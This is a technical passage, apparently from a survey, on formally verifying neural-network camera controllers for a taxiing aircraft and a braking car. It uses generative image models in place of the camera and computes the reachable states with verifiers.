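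The output is again an 8×16 greyscale image. Ma and colleagues had another reason to keep the generator small, since they used the verifier's bounds both in training the controller and in the final proof. They list the low resolution, the lack of colour and the small number of latent variables among the limitations.

| Generator | Training images | Output | Latent variables | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
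| Katz and colleagues, distilled | 10,000 | 8×16 grey | 2 | 232,000 |
| Cai and colleagues, convolutional | not published | 32×32 grey | 4 | 430,000 |
| Cai and colleagues, self-attention | not published | 32×32 colour | 4 | 3.86 million |
| Ma and colleagues, distilled | 20,000 per simulator | 8×16 grey | 10 | not stated |

Verifiers also work on larger generators, but on easier questions. The annual verifier competition includes a set of braking generators (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The images measure 32×32 or 64×64 pixels, and the networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. The discriminator also estimates the distance to the car in the image, and the verifier has to prove that this estimate stays close to the requested distance for a small range of requested distances and latent values.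 This checks whether the generator produces the requested distance, at least according to the discriminator. Each proof covers one pass through the network for one small box of inputs, whereas a closed-loop proof has to cover thousands of cells and many time steps.

### Which operations a verifier can bound

How hard a network is to verify depends on the types of operation in it as well as their number. Fully connected and convolutional layers are the easiest, because every output is a weighted sum of inputs with fixed weights. If the inputs lie in a box, the signs of the weights determine which corners give the exact minimum and maximum of each sum. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, is just as easy after training, because the mean and spread it uses are then fixed numbers and no longer depend on the current batch of images.

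ReLU is a straight line over inputs known to be all positive or all negative, so its bounds there are exact. They become loose when the input could have either sign. For inputs between −1 and 1, a verifier typically encloses the bent curve between straight lines, and at an input of 0 those lines allow outputs up to 0.5, although the true value is 0. Splitting the range at zero removes this error. Smooth curves such as tanh, which many generators use to limit the final pixel values, fit well between two lines as long as the input range is narrow.

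Layer normalisation is much harder to bound than batch normalisation, although the two look similar. It subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both computed from the features of the current image. In a layer with two features, one between 3 and 5 and the other equal to 0, the first is always exactly 1 after normalisation, because the standard deviation and the feature's distance from the mean are both half its original value. A verifier that bounds these two quantities separately gets a range of 1.5 to 2.5 for each, and so a range of 0.6 to 1.67 for their ratio. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the bound on the ratio becomes almost useless. Group normalisation, which does the same for groups of channels, has the same problem.

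Attention multiplies uncertain features together to compute its weights, passes the results through exponentials and a division so that the weights add up to 1, and then multiplies the weights by further uncertain features. For two numbers that each lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1, even where both numbers are 0. The number of products also grows quickly with the number of positions. On a 16×16 grid, comparing each position with every position, including itself, gives 65,536 weights.

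Akinwande and colleagues measured how attention affects verification of the part of the braking controller that estimates distance. They allowed ten GPU-hours to verify each of three versions on the same colour images. They proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with the much larger attention network from the original benchmark. The large network was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the other two, so replacing it with a convolutional network makes verification easier but the controller worse. The verification problem did not fit into the memory of an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, when the loop included the self-attention generator and ran at 20 commands per second.

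The vision transformers in the verifier competition show how far researchers simplify such networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the designers cut them to two or three layers, reduced the number of attention units and replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. These networks classify about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly. Even on these networks, the verifier Marabou gave unsound results, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). The optimisation software it relied on could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

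Larger images take more computation to analyze, even when every operation is easy to handle. Some of the tightest methods trace the bounds of each neuron back to the network's inputs, one neuron at a time, so an image layer of 96×96 pixels requires 9,216 separate calculations. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on a decoder without latent variables that produces images of that size, taken from another braking system. Simple interval arithmetic took 0.13 seconds per starting box. The backward method took 98 seconds but gave a range for the car's safety margin less than an eighth as wide. Geng and colleagues chose a mixed method that took about 2 seconds and gave intermediate bounds, because their analysis had to compute bounds thousands of times.

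Their result shows that 8×16 pixels is not a hard limit. But an analysis needs even more computation when it chains several steps into one network. Cai and colleagues chain up to three steps, which triples the number of image layers. Extra latent variables make the analysis harder still because they widen the range of images in each calculation.

### Diffusion and video models

GANs are no longer the usual choice for generating realistic images. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, and video models produce whole sequences of frames. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a closed-loop safety proof in which either type of model replaces the camera. Cai and colleagues suggested video GANs as future work that would require better scalability.

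The closest work uses diffusion models for other tasks. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) trains one to generate a system's future states instead of images, then constructs predicted reachable sets from those states. The guarantee is statistical: with a chosen confidence, the sets miss at most a chosen fraction of future states. This is weaker than a proof about every state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a diffusion model to search for failures rather than prove safety, by generating sensor errors that lead to collisions at a road junction.

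Some of the obstacles follow from how diffusion models work. A standard diffusion model starts with a random number for every pixel value, so a 32×32 grey image has 1,024 random inputs instead of four. This restores the large input space the generator was supposed to remove. The model then applies a large network, often with attention and group normalisation, dozens of times in a row, and the bounds loosen with every pass.

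In a video model, each frame depends on earlier ones, so the next image depends on more than the vehicle's current state and a few latent variables. The verifier would have to track the earlier frames, or the model's internal memory of them, as part of the state. Video models also give less precise control over the scene. *Point as Skeleton* (2026) notes that recent driving models that generate video step by step are designed for a different purpose than closed-loop simulation, and that they control individual road users less directly than a simulator that updates every object's position at each step.

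Distillation might avoid some of these problems, since the verifier never has to analyse the network that the small generator copies. A diffusion model could in principle replace the convolutional GAN in Katz and colleagues' method. But their small network could copy the large one because both took the same two latent variables as input. With a diffusion model, a researcher would first have to find a few variables that capture the useful variation in a thousand random inputs.

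## Latent variables and the conditions they cover

The ranges that a verifier receives for the latent variables together form the latent box *Z*. For the taxiing aircraft the box is a square, because the generator has two latent variables. A proof holds for every point in the box, so at a state *s* it covers the images

G(s) = { g(s, z) : z in Z }

This set replaces *H*(*s*), the images that the real camera could record. After training, only the choice of *Z* determines which conditions the proof covers.

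Like mode collapse, a smaller latent box makes a proof easier, even when the images it excludes are realistic. If the box shrinks to a single point, the generator produces one image per state, and the proof covers only a camera in unchanging conditions.

The grid divides only the states, so for each cell the analysis must find the lowest and highest command over the entire latent box. The verifier of Katz and colleagues splits its inputs into smaller pieces to tighten these bounds, then combines the results for all the pieces, so the final range still covers every condition.

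### How much of the latent range the proofs include

When Katz and colleagues examined their first verification results, they found that latent values near the edges of the training range, −1 to 1, often produced images with artefacts, so they restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8 for the final analysis. This excludes 36 per cent of the latent values used in training, because the smaller square has 0.8² = 64 per cent of the original area.

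Proofs would still have been valid with the artefacts left in the box, but harder to obtain, because the controller would also have had to respond safely to pictures that no camera takes. Removing the artefacts is reasonable, but the cut selects latent values rather than images, so it may also remove some realistic views. Katz and colleagues checked how closely the remaining images matched the training data and found no significant loss. With more latent variables, the same cut would remove a larger share of the box, keeping 41 per cent of its volume with four variables and 11 per cent with ten.

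The braking generator has a much narrower box. Cai and colleagues verified it with each of its four latent variables between −0.01 and 0.01. Their appendix gives the distribution of these variables as a standard normal, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw falls within ±0.01 with a probability of 0.8 per cent. All four do so with a probability of

0.00798⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

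or about once in 250 million draws. On average, a random draw lies 1.9 units from the centre of the latent space, while the corners of the box are only 0.02 units away.

The proof may cover more than four billionths of the generator's images, because many latent values may produce nearly the same image. If the generator ignored three of its four latent variables, the box would cover the images from 0.8 per cent of draws. If it ignored all four, as it would after a complete mode collapse, the box would cover every image it can produce.

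But such a small box probably contains very little variation. Suppose that moving one latent variable by one standard deviation changes a pixel by 0.2, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and that smaller moves change it roughly in proportion. Moving from the centre of the box to its edge then changes the pixel by 0.002, and moving all four variables changes it by at most 0.008, or about two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. This is closer to the effect of faint sensor noise than to that of a change in the weather. To measure how much variation the box leaves out, one could generate images from latent values drawn from the full normal distribution and find the closest image in the box to each. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Akinwande and colleagues, who used the same generator and box, report such a comparison.

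The braking results for this generator are therefore informative about the car's motion and the computation of reachable sets, but probably not very informative about changing light or weather. Cai and colleagues write that wider latent ranges, among other extensions, will require faster or tighter verification methods.

### Latent values that change at every step

The environment can change during a run, so an analysis also has to specify how the latent variables change over time. Let *F*(*s*, *z*) be the state that follows *s* when the controller receives the image *g*(*s*, *z*). If the latent values may change at every step, the system follows

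sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, zₖ), with any zₖ in Z at each step

If they stay fixed, one value applies to the whole run:

sₖ₊₁ = F(sₖ, z), with one z in Z for all steps

Cai et al. and Akinwande et al. both use the first version. Neither version suits every part of the environment. The taxiing aircraft moves 5 m between images, so the visible part of a centreline dash can change from one image to the next, but the sun hardly moves during a 20-second run, and a shadow across the runway may affect several images in a row.

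The difference matters because a controller can correct for errors that vary at random much better than for an error that stays the same. Suppose the taxiing network estimates the aircraft's heading perfectly but always adds an error *b* to its position. The steering angle is then

φ = −0.74 (p + b) − 0.44 θ

The aircraft's path settles only when its position stops changing, which requires *θ* = 0, and its heading stops changing, which requires *φ* = 0. Together these conditions give *p* = −*b*. If the network always places the aircraft half a metre too far to the right, the aircraft ends up half a metre to the left of the centreline, where the estimated position is zero. Similarly, a constant one-degree error in the heading shifts the final position by 0.44/0.74 = 0.59 m.

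Now suppose that the position error *e* is different for each image. For small angles, with headings in degrees, one second of motion under a fixed steering angle gives approximately

p′ = 0.969 p + 0.069 θ − 0.031 e

θ′ = −0.74 p + 0.56 θ − 0.74 e

If the errors are independent and average zero, these equations give the aircraft's position a standard deviation 0.28 times that of the errors. For example, if the error for each image is randomly +0.5 m or −0.5 m, the aircraft's position varies around the centreline with a standard deviation of 0.14 m. A constant error of 0.5 m moves the aircraft 0.41 m from the centreline after ten seconds and almost 0.5 m after twenty.

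A simulation that draws new latent values at every step will almost never produce the constant error. If two errors are equally likely, the chance that all 20 images in a run have the same one is about 1 in 524,000. Even in 5,000 runs, the chance of this happening at least once is only about one per cent. The simulated aircraft would stay close to the centreline, making the controller look more accurate than it is under a steady low sun. Testers can avoid this by also simulating runs in which the latent values stay fixed.

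A set-based proof doesn't have this weakness. It allows every latent value in the box at every step, including the same value each time, so a proof for freely changing latent values also holds for fixed ones. For example, if the possible errors range from −0.5 to 0.5 m, the reachable set includes aircraft that settle half a metre to the left or right.

The drawback is that the proof also has to cover impossible sequences. Akinwande and colleagues later trained a braking model whose latent variable is the height of the sun. They kept the sun fixed during each training run, but their proof allows the sun's height to change at every step, so it includes runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to directly overhead in 0.05 seconds. A safety result is still valid, but an inconclusive result may be due to such jumps, and a simulated collision that depends on them would not show that the car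 is unsafe under a real sun.

One way to exclude the jumps is to treat the latent variable as a part of the state that never changes. For taxiing, with 128 divisions in each dimension, this would turn a two-dimensional grid of 16,384 cells into a four-dimensional grid of 268 million. A method that takes less computation is to divide the sun's range into, say, ten slices of nine degrees and analyze each separately. The sun could still jump within a slice but not between slices, and the ten proofs together would cover every run with a fixed sun.

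Cai and colleagues give each step in a chain its own latent variables, so their three-step braking network has 14 inputs: the distance, the speed and three sets of four latent variables. If the steps shared one set, the network would have only six inputs, and the proof would have to cover fewer sequences. It would still cover conditions that stay fixed over the three steps, but not conditions that change during them.

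### Removing the latent variables

Training does not tie either of the two latent variables to a particular condition, so an engineer who knows that a proof covers values between −0.8 and 0.8 still cannot tell whether it covers dusk or a dirty lens.

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, conclude that verification works better without latent variables. They argue that nobody can choose sensible limits for variables without a physical meaning, and that wide limits make the reachable sets grow very large. They also argue that the random inputs designers use to get varied pictures from image generators conflict with a verifier's need for a precise description of the images that belong to a state.

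The same latent range, ±0.8, can cover different shares of the draws for different generators. Geng and colleagues adopted the range from Katz and colleagues for their own cGANs, but drew the latent values from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one. With two latent variables, the range includes 33 per cent of draws for Geng and colleagues, compared with 64 per cent for Katz and colleagues.

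Their alternative is a decoder, a network that expands a few numbers into an image. It takes only the state and produces one 96×96-pixel grey image, so the set of images for a cell of states varies only because the state does. They call it a deterministic world model. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of states and images for each benchmark, with the loss

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ (gᵢ(s) − oᵢ)² + λ ‖π(g(s)) − π(o)‖²

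where *N* is the number of pixels and λ = 0.001. The first term compares the pixels of the generated and recorded images. It gives dark pixels a larger weight *wᵢ*, because the important objects in these benchmarks are mostly darker than the background. The second term compares the controller's commands for the two images, so training also corrects small visual errors that would change the command. This ties the model to one controller. A second controller may respond strongly to details that the first one ignored, and the training would not have protected them.

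The benchmarks are simple simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. In CartPole, a moving cart balances a pole. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley, and in Pendulum, a motor swings a rod upright. For one small range of pendulum states, Geng and colleagues compared the lowest and highest values each pixel could take. With two latent variables between −0.1 and 0.1, the cGAN's bounds let the rod spread into what should have been background and added noise elsewhere. When MountainCar was analyzed in closed loop with a cGAN, the reachable sets grew to cover the whole state space, so the verifier could not identify any successful starting states.

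Geng and colleagues compare the deterministic model and the cGAN more directly in *Action-Guided Reachability*, the revised version of this work, which adds a braking benchmark. They started both models from the same boxes of states and used the same verifier. The deterministic model's reachable tubes, which combine the reachable sets from all time steps, were between 2 and 637 times smaller than the cGAN's. Its robustness interval, the range of possible values for the margin by which a run meets or misses its goal, was between 1.9 and 69 times narrower.

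A smaller tube is an advantage only if it still contains the behavior the real camera would cause. Geng and colleagues define the camera as a function from the state to the image, with no environment *ω*. This fits the three Gym tasks, where a program draws a simple picture of the state without weather or changing light. Any variation that a cGAN adds there is an error, and removing it makes the model more accurate and the tube smaller. Their comparisons therefore show that unnecessary latent variables are harmful, but not that a model of an outdoor camera can do without latent variables.

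For a camera outdoors, some of the extra width in the reachable sets may be necessary. Fixing both latent variables at zero would make the taxiing generator deterministic, and its reachable sets would shrink or stay the same. But the proof would then cover only one view per state, even though a centreline dash may or may not be visible from the same state. A deterministic decoder trained on the taxiing images would not solve this, because it would average the views with and without the dash into a blur. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have difficulty with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

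### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues agree that random latent variables do not correspond to a clear range of conditions. But they object that a deterministic model "has no variation to bound", although environmental variation is what makes vision-based control hard to verify. So they keep the latent variables but make each one a physical quantity recorded with the training images. They call the result a stochastic world model, although it has no random input and always produces the same image for a given state and latent values.

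The colour model for the braking car has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 degrees at the horizon to 90 degrees overhead. The data came from 240 simulated drives in CARLA, with the controller acting on the true state. A sun altitude was chosen for each drive, and the drives produced 13,056 images. Of the 240 drives, 150 were used for training and the rest for validation and testing, so no test image came from a drive used in training.

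The network first builds an image from the state alone. One layer turns the distance and speed into 32 channels, each a 4×4 grid of numbers. Three stages of transposed convolution each double the width and height, producing eight 32×32 channels. A last convolution combines these into a colour image. The whole network has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the self-attention generator for the same car.

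The sun's altitude enters only near the end, through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). This operation rescales and shifts each channel:

FiLM(h; z) = (1 + γ(z)) ⊙ h + β(z),  (γ, β)(z) = Wz + b

Here *h* contains the channels, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own scaling factor. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* (unrelated to the position error above) are learned. If a channel has the value 0.2 for the road and 0.8 for a painted line, then *γ* = −0.5 and *β* = 0.1 leave the road at 0.2 and lower the line to 0.5. This halves the contrast between them without moving the line.

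The model applies FiLM twice, first to the eight channels and then to the colour image, just before a final tanh function limits the pixel values. *W* and *b* start at zero in both places, so FiLM initially changes nothing and the image depends only on the state. Training then adds the effect of the sun. Akinwande and colleagues designed it this way so that the state would determine the scene's geometry and the latent variable would determine its appearance.

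The arrangement also limits the lighting effects that the model can represent. At a fixed state, each FiLM operation multiplies its input by one linear function of the sun's altitude and adds another. After two such operations, every pixel is at most a quadratic function of the altitude before the final tanh. A quadratic can describe gradual brightening or a single smooth dip. As the sun rises, the model can blend its eight channels in different proportions, but it cannot move a sharp shadow across the road, because each pixel would have to change abruptly from light to dark when the shadow's edge reached it.

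Training needs no discriminator, because the loss compares the generated image directly with the recorded one:

L = ‖g(s, z) − o‖₁ + 1 − SSIM(g(s, z), o)

The first term measures absolute differences between pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. The loss does not involve the controller, unlike that of Geng and colleagues. Training takes about 30 seconds on an H100 graphics processor. On held-out data, the model's images were closer to the recorded ones than the self-attention generator's were.

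The model is also easier to bound than one with attention. Its only unusual operation is the product of *γ*(*z*) and *h*, which both vary within a cell. The standard linear bounds on a product are wrong by at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges. If *γ* varies by 0.5 over the sun's full range and a value in *h* varies by 0.04 within the cell, the error is at most 0.005. Smaller cells reduce the error further, even if the range of the sun stays the same.

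With this model, a proof over the full latent box covers every sun altitude from 0 to 90 degrees, as far as the model reproduces the sun's effect correctly. If the car were unsafe only when the sun was below 10 degrees, engineers could verify the remaining range and forbid using the car when the sun is below that angle. Cutting the range of an unlabelled latent variable does not give them a rule that a driver or operator could follow.

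But the box includes only conditions that somebody chose and recorded. The braking model has no latent variable for rain, fog, cloud or the sun's compass direction. If two recorded images have the same distance, speed and sun altitude but different backgrounds, the pixel loss favours a compromise between them, as it does in a deterministic model. An engineer can calculate the sun's altitude for a real image from the time and place, but would find it much harder to quantify dirt or worn paint. A GAN can in principle learn such variation from unlabelled images, although nothing guarantees that it will. Akinwande and colleagues used no physical latent variables in the world models they trained on the taxiing images, so their evidence for such variables comes from one variable in one simulated scene.

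The two groups disagree less than their terms suggest. If the sun stays fixed during a run, treating its altitude as a third component of the state makes the stochastic model deterministic. Geng and colleagues already do this for properties of the car. In one version of their braking benchmark, the state includes the strength of the brakes and the deceleration without braking, both unknown but constant during a run, to represent road friction and brake wear. The camera shows neither quantity, but the same method would work for one that it does show. The groups still disagree about whether the benefit of including a condition justifies the wider sets, which depends on how much the condition changes the images.

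### An autoencoder labelled by steering command

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, interpret latent values by the commands associated with them. They use a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the compressed codes close to a chosen distribution, here a mixture of 16 Gaussians, which allows the codes to form separate clusters.

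The autoencoder compresses greyscale road images of 80×64 pixels into eight latent variables. It does not receive the vehicle's state, so these variables must describe the car's position on the road as well as the appearance of the scene. Parameshwaran and Wang label each image's latent code with the steering command for that image, then collect the codes for a given range of commands, such as all those that steer to one side. They enclose these codes in a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents, and enlarge it slightly. This polytope replaces the latent box, and a verifier checks whether the decoder followed by the controller gives a command in the intended range for every point in it.

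The checks are fast because they involve only eight inputs instead of 5,120 pixels. Parameshwaran and Wang proved that two controllers met all five requirements for ordinary images, with each proof taking less than a second. They then retrained the autoencoder with brightened, darkened or blurred images. When the brightness varied by up to 20 per cent, one controller no longer met the requirement for moderate steering to one side.

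The polytopes leave out many codes. Parameshwaran and Wang build them from samples within two standard deviations of the average code for a range of commands. That distance covers 95 per cent of a normal distribution in one dimension, but only 14 per cent in eight dimensions if the codes form a round Gaussian cloud. The polytopes' flat faces can also enclose unsuitable codes. If the images for one command form two clusters, the polytope includes the space between them, where the decoder may produce images for which a different command is correct.

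The source of the labels also affects which errors the check can detect. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot, but their formal definition uses the commands of the controller under test. The check can reveal a controller that steers the wrong way if the labels come from the autopilot. If they come from the controller itself, the check mainly tests whether similar images lead to similar commands, and a consistently wrong controller could pass.

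In either case, the method does not close the control loop. It checks one command at a time, without the vehicle's dynamics, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave the analysis of reachable states to future work. That analysis would require knowing which codes are possible at each position and heading. Labels based on steering commands do not provide this, because two positions can require the same command and still lead to different next images. The analysis would require either labeling the codes with the vehicle's state or giving the state to the decoder as an input, as the other surrogates do.

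## Computing where the vehicle can go with the generator in the loop

When the generator replaces the camera, a verifier can bound the command for one cell of states. To compute where the vehicle can go over many steps, a program repeats this for every cell and links the results.

### The basic algorithm

Katz and colleagues divided the taxiing states into 16,384 cells and treated every cell *c* in the same way:

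1. A neural network verifier bounds the command over all states in *c* and all latent values in the latent box.
2. The dynamics turn the cell and the range of commands into a box of possible next states.
3. The program marks every cell that this box touches. These cells form the successor set *N*(*c*).

Once the program has done this for the whole grid, it no longer needs the neural networks. It now has a map with arrows from each cell to its successors, which it can search in either direction.

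A forward search starts with the cells *C*₀ that cover the starting states and follows the arrows:

Cₖ₊₁ = all cells in N(c), for every c in Cₖ

If *C*ₖ₊₁ equals *C*ₖ, the search has converged. The vehicle can never leave this set of cells, so a finite computation gives a guarantee that holds for all time.

A backward search finds the cells from which the vehicle may reach an unsafe cell. Let *M*ₖ(*c*) be 1 if this may happen within *k* steps and 0 if it cannot:

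M₀(c) = 1 if c contains an unsafe state, otherwise 0

Mₖ₊₁(c) = max( M₀(c), largest Mₖ(c′) among the cells c′ in N(c) )

A value can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so the recursion eventually stops changing any values. Cells that are still 0 at that point are safe for all time. The others are inconclusive unless a simulation finds a real failure in them.

### One step of the taxiing aircraft

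Consider the cell in which the aircraft is between 4.984 and 5.156 m from the centreline and its nose points between 0 and 0.469 degrees outwards. Suppose the verifier has bounded the steering angle between −4.3 and −3.5 degrees. Perfect estimates would give angles between −4.02 and −3.69 degrees, so the assumed bounds leave some room for perception errors. After a time step of 0.05 s, the largest possible position is

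5.156 + 5 × 0.05 × sin 0.469° = 5.158 m

The steering turns the nose inwards by between 0.175 and 0.215 degrees, so the new heading error lies between −0.215 and 0.294 degrees. The aircraft moves outwards by at most 2 mm, but that is enough to cross the cell's outer edge. The box therefore touches four cells, two in each direction, and the analysis has to carry all four forward, including states as far out as 5.328 m.

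The same thing happens at the next step, because the outer cell again contains states at its edge with the nose pointing outwards. If the program rounds up to whole cells every 0.05 s, the computed set can grow by 17 cm each time and reach the runway's edge after 29 steps, or 1.45 s. The steering does not prevent this, because turning the nose out of this row of headings in one step would take 9.3 degrees of steering, and the control law gives less than 8 degrees even at the runway's edge. An aircraft that keeps steering at least 3.5 degrees inwards would actually drift less than 4 mm before turning back.

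Cai and colleagues use the term "multi-step error" for the surplus from rounding up to whole cells, because it builds up from one step to the next. They distinguish it from "one-step error", the difference between the true set of next states and the box around it.

One-step error arises partly because the analysis bounds the command separately from the state. An aircraft whose nose points further outwards receives a stronger inward command, but the basic algorithm combines the largest heading error with the weakest command in the cell. With perfect estimates and one second of motion, the new heading error is approximately

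θ′ = θ + φ = 0.56 θ − 0.74 p

in degrees. Over the example cell, this expression varies by 0.39 degrees. Bounding *φ* on its own and then adding *θ* gives a range of 0.80 degrees, about twice as wide.

In the taxiing benchmark, the controller holds each steering angle for a full second, so the program can move the box through all twenty small time steps before it rounds, which limits multi-step error. In the example, the aircraft is then between 4.81 and 5.05 m from the centreline, with its nose pointing 3.0 to 4.3 degrees inwards. The box touches twelve cells, and in all of them the aircraft is heading back towards the centreline.

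Katz and colleagues computed the reachable set from every position within 10 m of the centreline and every heading within 10 degrees, and found that it shrank and converged in 20 seconds. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reproduced that time with their own implementation, and attribute small differences between the two series of reachable sets to how the physics and the network's bounds were treated. When Cai and colleagues reran the original method as a baseline, it converged at 22 seconds. The convergence time therefore depends on the analysis as well as the aircraft, and the size of the final set is a better measure of precision.

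### Composition

Cai and colleagues reduced one-step error by adding the dynamics to the network that the verifier analyses, a method they call composition. The verifier then bounds the next state directly, so it can account for how the command depends on the state.

The simpler of two ways to compute where the vehicle can go is to treat its dynamics as a last layer of the network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a verifier can bound the combined expression the same way it bounds a network alone, and can process tens of thousands of pieces of the input box at once on a graphics processor.

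This approach failed for the taxiing aircraft. The verifier's initial bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the dynamics becomes infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore used nnenum, a verifier that computes the exact outputs of a ReLU network as a collection of star sets. A star set is a region with flat faces that also records which inputs led to which outputs. They replaced the nonlinear dynamics with a linear approximation and added a bound on its error. The method is more precise but works only for moderately sized networks whose activations are all ReLU.

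A newer method, from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), could remove this restriction. It encloses a nonlinear part of the dynamics between two flat surfaces, one below and one above. The enclosure is valid for any slope, so the program can search for the slopes that give the tightest result. Where the gap between the surfaces is too wide, the program divides the region and fits new surfaces. An ordinary neural network verifier can then analyse the dynamics and the controller together over several time steps.

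### Unrolling

To reduce multi-step error, Cai and colleagues joined several rounds of generator, controller and dynamics into one long network and rounded to cells only at the end. They call this unrolling. A two-step version rounds half as often as a one-step version. The program still has to check the states between roundings, or it could miss a collision.

From one taxiing cell, the baseline method reached 18 cells after one second, and composition reduced this to 13. After two seconds, the baseline reached 55 cells, composition alone 40, and composition with two-step unrolling 25. Over the full range of starting states, the three methods converged to sets of different sizes:

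| Method | Converged after | Cells in the final set |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, rerun by Cai and colleagues | 22 s | 661 |
| Composition, one step | 22 s | 383 |
| Composition, two steps | 26 s | 240 |

The baseline's final set is 175 per cent larger than the two-step method's.

The extra precision can decide whether a proof succeeds. When Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells and started the aircraft within 9 m of the centreline, the two-step method proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway, but the baseline and one-step methods did not. With the original cells and a less thoroughly trained controller that returned the aircraft to the centreline more slowly, both new methods succeeded and the baseline failed.

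This precision took 51 hours of computing time for the one-step analysis of the taxiing grid and 3,955 hours for the two-step analysis, totaled across machines with different hardware. Cai and colleagues did not attempt a three-step analysis.

### Why slower control was easier to verify

The braking controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds, so the car moves only a short distance between commands. This makes multi-step error much worse than in the taxiing benchmark. The dynamics are linear, so Cai and colleagues could add them as a network layer and use α,β-CROWN. For each cell, they ran simulations to find successors that the car certainly reaches, then widened this range one cell at a time until the verifier could prove that it contained every next state.

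At 20 commands per second, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. Such a car rolls less than 3 cm before it stops, even with a braking command of zero. But in one time step it can move up to 1.5 cm and enter the next cell, and it may still be moving unless the command is at least 0.64. The analysis then has to include every position in that next cell, again at speeds up to 0.3 m/s. Over many time steps, the computed set expands from cell to cell until it reaches the obstacle.

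Two-step unrolling proved 384 cells safe, and three-step unrolling proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 inconclusive. Longer chains took too long to analyse.

Cai and colleagues then made the controller slower, issuing 10 or 5 commands per second. One would expect this to make the car less safe, and simulations did find slightly more unsafe cells: 3,521 at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz. Yet the analysis proved many more cells safe. The reason becomes clear when the results are arranged by the time between roundings:

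| Time between roundings | Control rate | Unrolled steps | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 |

The number of safe cells depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Two steps at 20 Hz and one step at 10 Hz both cover a tenth of a second and give nearly the same result. The slower controller was easier to verify because the car moved further between roundings, so each rounding added less relative to that movement. With three-step unrolling, 38.7 per cent of cells remained inconclusive at 20 Hz, 7.4 per cent at 10 Hz and 3.5 per cent at 5 Hz.

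The car's mechanics help explain the jump between 0.10 and 0.15 seconds. Each row of cells covers a speed range of 0.3 m/s. With a command of zero, the car loses 0.25 m/s in 0.10 seconds, so the computed set may stay in the same row and creep towards the obstacle. In 0.15 seconds the car loses at least 0.38 m/s, so every state moves to a lower row.

The 2,669 cells proved safe at 20 Hz therefore provide little evidence about the car's vision. Under the dynamics, the car stops in time from every start in about 3,800 cells even if the command stays at zero. The analysis failed to prove more than a thousand of these cells safe, even though the images could not have affected the outcome there.

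ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same pattern in the taxiing benchmark. With a fixed-rate analysis, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 90 per cent of the cells at 1 Hz (one command per second), 89 per cent at 2 Hz, 76 per cent at 10 Hz and none at 100 Hz. They then developed a method for continuously changing steering, with which they proved the same property for 84 per cent of the cells. In each cell, the method replaces the generator and controller with a linear function plus an error band, which an existing tool for differential equations can analyse.

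The result assumes that the true command stays within the error band. Neural network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute this for about 80 per cent of the cells, and they found commands outside the band in a few others. Widening the bands by 10 per cent lowered the share of safe cells to 83 per cent but changed the verifiers' results little.

### Five analyses for the braking car

Akinwande and colleagues also divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, but followed each cell separately through up to 238 time steps, without rounding its reachable set to whole grid cells. This takes more computation because results can no longer be reused across cells whose paths overlap. They used up to five analyses on each cell, starting with the one that needed the least computation.

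Falsification tests each cell for crashes by simulating 5,000 random starts and sequences of latent values. A targeted search then runs five rounds of 4,000 samples. If any run ends in a crash, the cell needs no further analysis.

Forward analysis computes a box of possible states after each time step. It proves a cell safe if the upper bound on the car's speed reaches zero while the lower bound on the distance is still positive.

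The program tightens the boxes by adjusting the slopes of the linear bounds and dividing each cell into up to 6×6 pieces, or 12×12 for three difficult cells. A cell counts as verified only if the program proves every piece safe.

**Symbolic analysis** unrolls several steps, as Cai and colleagues did, to keep track of how the states at different times depend on each other.

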